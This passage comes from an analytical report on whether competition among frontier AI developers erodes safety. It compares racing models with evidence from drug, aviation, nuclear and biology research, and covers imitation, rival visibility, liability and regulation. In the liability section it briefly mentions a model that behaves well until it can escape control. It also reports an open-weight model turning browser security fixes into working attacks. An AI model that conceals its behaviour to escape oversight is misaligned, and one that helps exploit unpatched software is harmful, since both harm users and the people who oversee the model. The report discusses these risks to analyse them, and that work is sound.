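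How much of the added risk is due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first, the contest or developers' disregard for part of the danger. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the danger, removing the contest cuts the risk from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because each cause amplifies the other, so a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger will also take more risk to win a prize.

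These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then set the reward for speed high enough to make them do so. The contest's role is large mostly because of that choice.

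Both this model and the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* are about speed. Gan fixes safety research at 5% of computing power, and Fudenberg and Koh let safety advance by itself, so no developer in either model can cut corners as defined here. In both models, racing is dangerous because AI improves before people have learned to control it. A developer could therefore complete every planned test and still add to the danger by going fast.

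### How the assumptions compare with the evidence

All of these models assume that firms calculate the best response to their rivals. Real firms seem less responsive, at least in early research, where drug companies barely adjusted their budgets to one another's. People in the AI-race experiment also hardly reacted when the maximum risk of a setback rose from 60% to 90%. That result is a problem for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms slow down because the danger is high. If managers are as insensitive to danger as those players were, a greater risk may not slow them down.

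Armstrong and colleagues assume that dropping precautions always brings a team closer to winning. The protein studies support a weaker trade-off between time and quality. Biologists who expected a rival planned to spend about a third less time while skipping few checks. The models also omit most of what protected users elsewhere, such as inspectors, reputations and customers who leave.

None of the evidence tests the assumption that one firm's failure could ruin all its competitors. Boeing's crashes, for example, posed no such threat to Airbus. On this point the models go beyond the data, so their usefulness depends on whether their reasoning is sound and whether AI could cause such a disaster.

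The models also differ on whether one careful company helps. According to UChicago News, rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues slow down too when one company credibly promises caution. In Gan's simulation, if one developer cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, rivals could speed up if one developer held back slightly.

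### The prize and how long a lead lasts

When the prize is larger, competitors lose more from each week of delay. The leading AI developers were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, far more than a garage or a protein laboratory could win. This is a reason to expect more haste in AI than in most of the industries studied.

The exclusivity of the prize matters as much. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several advantages of launching first. Early users supply data that improves the model, and customers find it harder to change provider once an AI assistant has learned their habits. But OpenAI was planning an enormous share sale while it trailed Anthropic, so second place can pay too. Developers may still overestimate how much they would lose by coming second. Structural biologists greatly overestimated this, and people who believe that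 the winner of the AI race will decide humanity's future could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

When rivals can easily imitate the leader, the prize is less exclusive because a lead soon disappears. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions, which are harder for developers to prepare for.

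When rivals can copy an advance quickly, the leader gains less from rushing but also has little time to spend on safety. If a developer holds back a dangerous ability for a year, an open-weight model may offer it within months. Imitation probably weakens the motive to beat rivals by a few weeks and makes caution seem more futile. Imitation also limits what we can learn from patent races, whose winners can keep imitators out.

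Instant imitation would have a very different effect. In Gan's model, developers that publish every discovery immediately slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none can get ahead and each one's research adds to a danger they all face. Real releases are late and incomplete. They also reach foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

Choi and colleagues point out that a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next model faster, so a lead in AI could compound and last longer. A disk-drive maker could not use its best drive to design a better one. If the compounding is strong, a month's lead today could become a year's lead later, and developers would have far more reason to hurry at the start. The eventual leader might then have time to be careful, as in the laboratory races where followers gave up once they were far behind. Released models so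 far show little sign of runaway leads. Epoch AI estimated the gap between open and closed models at about three months in October 2025, and its later estimate was similar, at four months. But released models are a poor guide to how far apart developers are internally, where the compounding would begin.

### What rivals can see

*Racing to the Precipice* implies that developers should know less about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh want them to know more. The conclusions differ because the firms in the two models learn different things at different times. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, after learning how skilled their rivals are, and a leader that discovers a rival close behind drops precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing, so a firm can see a rival slow down and respond, which makes restraint safer.

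Frontier developers see each other's launches but usually not each other's unreleased models or skipped tests. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer can race in secret until it launches, and by then it has a lead that its rival cannot remove. When the danger is moderate, developers keep holding back only if each would soon find out that the other had started racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by reporting internal progress earlier.

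Being able to see a rival stop may still not be enough to end a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that can stop but never restart. If each sees the other's decision immediately, both stop by a predictable point. If news travels slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm gains little from stopping until its rival notices. If it travels moderately fast, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. And if each thinks it likely that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster, even if both would have been willing to stop.

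At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their answers fit the model's middle ground, in which companies would like to stop together but can't be sure the others will stop. The answers don't show what either company would do if a rival stopped.

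### Repair after release

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault for all its users at once, or withdraw the model. To fix a fault, an aircraft maker has to ground planes, and a structural biologist may have to grow new crystals. AI should therefore do better on everyday faults, such as wrong answers, than the evidence from proteins or drugs suggests. Because repair is easy, developers are also more tempted to launch early and fix problems later, but that is sensible if the problems do little harm in the meantime.

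Fixing faults after release is a poor plan when they do lasting damage or spread beyond the developer's reach. Nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded. Fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Slow patches were a moderate problem in the browser study, but they become more serious as AI makes it cheap to exploit the delay.

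Choi and colleagues model a race in which two firms can launch now or spend more time testing, and can withdraw a product that proves unsafe. If launching first brings a big enough advantage, both may launch too early. But if tests reveal little and the two products are likely to share faults, each firm may prefer to let the other launch first and discover the problems. The same kind of waiting followed the Final Rule. It can happen in AI, since developers learn from each other's incidents, but the large rewards for attracting early users encourage them to launch first.

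### Who pays for the harm

The industries that kept their safety record under competition had inspectors who could quickly penalize carelessness. Frontier AI developers lose customers when their models give unreliable answers, but they lose little when their models are used to attack third parties, unless a court or regulator steps in. A catastrophe might also kill a developer's own staff and managers, a danger garage owners did not face when they gave lenient tests. This gives developers a personal reason to be careful, but each would still bear only part of the harm and may expect a rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

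As with nuclear plants, liability is most effective against harms that a company could pay for. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company. Alphabet and Microsoft could each pay that much from their own assets, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence them. Insurers can act as private inspectors, but existing policies exclude harms such as the failure of critical infrastructure, so insurers have little reason to check for the worst AI accidents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants the law to require insurance against catastrophes.

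Liability could still help prevent disasters too large for anyone to pay for. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that small and enormous accidents can come from the same failure to control a model's behaviour. A developer that fears lawsuits over the small accidents would then have reason to fix the fault behind both. The argument fails for dangers that cause no small accidents first, such as a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control.

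Regulation of frontier AI is newer and less tested than regulation of aircraft or nuclear plants. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because developers also put more into making AI more capable. Adding a common rule on speed lowered it to 4%. The model does not include corner-cutting, which the accord's audits could still prevent.

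### Reasons to expect worse, and better

The best argument that AI will be worse than other industries is that those industries learned from accidents they survived. Airlines and nuclear plants built up inspection over decades of crashes, leaks and near misses, and their competitors did not become several times more capable within a year. AI developers may have far less time. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month race, when AI is doing much of the research. Cutting a few weeks of testing then could matter more than cutting a year of testing earlier in the race. The prize is also larger, the most important work is hidden, and the worst harm would exceed any damages a court could make a company pay. None of the industries studied combined all of these conditions.

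The best argument that frontier AI developers will do better is that there are only a few leading ones, and they share an unusually strong interest in avoiding disaster. Corner-cutting by one developer could destroy all the others, a risk that a lenient garage never posed to its competitors. The biggest developers have publicly endorsed a slower pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic have paused training after incidents. The leading developers are rich enough to buy more testing instead of cutting it, and embedded evaluators could show each of them whether the others are holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that selfish companies might then slow down without being forced to.

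The pessimistic argument is stronger for catastrophic harm, because the optimistic one holds only if companies recognise the danger in time and can see each other's restraint, and neither is certain. For everyday faults that users notice and developers can fix, there is no good reason to expect AI to be worse than other software.

### Which findings transfer

The ratings in the table are judgements of how likely it is that the mechanism behind each finding also operates in frontier AI. They don't measure the size of the effect, which could be very different there.

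| Finding | Source industry | Condition needed | Does frontier AI meet it? | Confidence in transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms do not match rivals' research budgets | Early drug research | Launch is years away | Rarely | Low |
| Firms wait to learn from rivals | Drug trials | Going ahead is costly and rivals' results are visible | Partly | Low |
| Leaders delay to protect an old product | Disk drives | No rival is about to replace it | Rarely | Low |
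| Competitors try hardest when level | Laboratory races | They can see a small gap | Mostly | Medium |
| Those slightly behind take more risk | Weightlifting | A gamble could win a better place | Partly | Low for safety |
| Fear of a rival shortens work and lowers its quality | Structural biology | More time improves the work and delay may lose the reward | Yes, for final tests | Medium to high |
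| Rushed final checks go with more harm | Drug approvals | Late checks still find or limit dangers | Probably | Medium |
| Competition makes firms less careful | Emissions tests, car exhausts | Carelessness costs the firm little | Yes, for some harm to outsiders | Medium |
| Safety holds up under competition | Nuclear plants, airlines | Inspectors can quickly stop an unsafe firm | Not reliably | Low at present |
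| A rival's launch leads to a missing safeguard | The 737 MAX | Commercial promises limit what engineers may do | Outsiders can't tell | Medium that it can happen |
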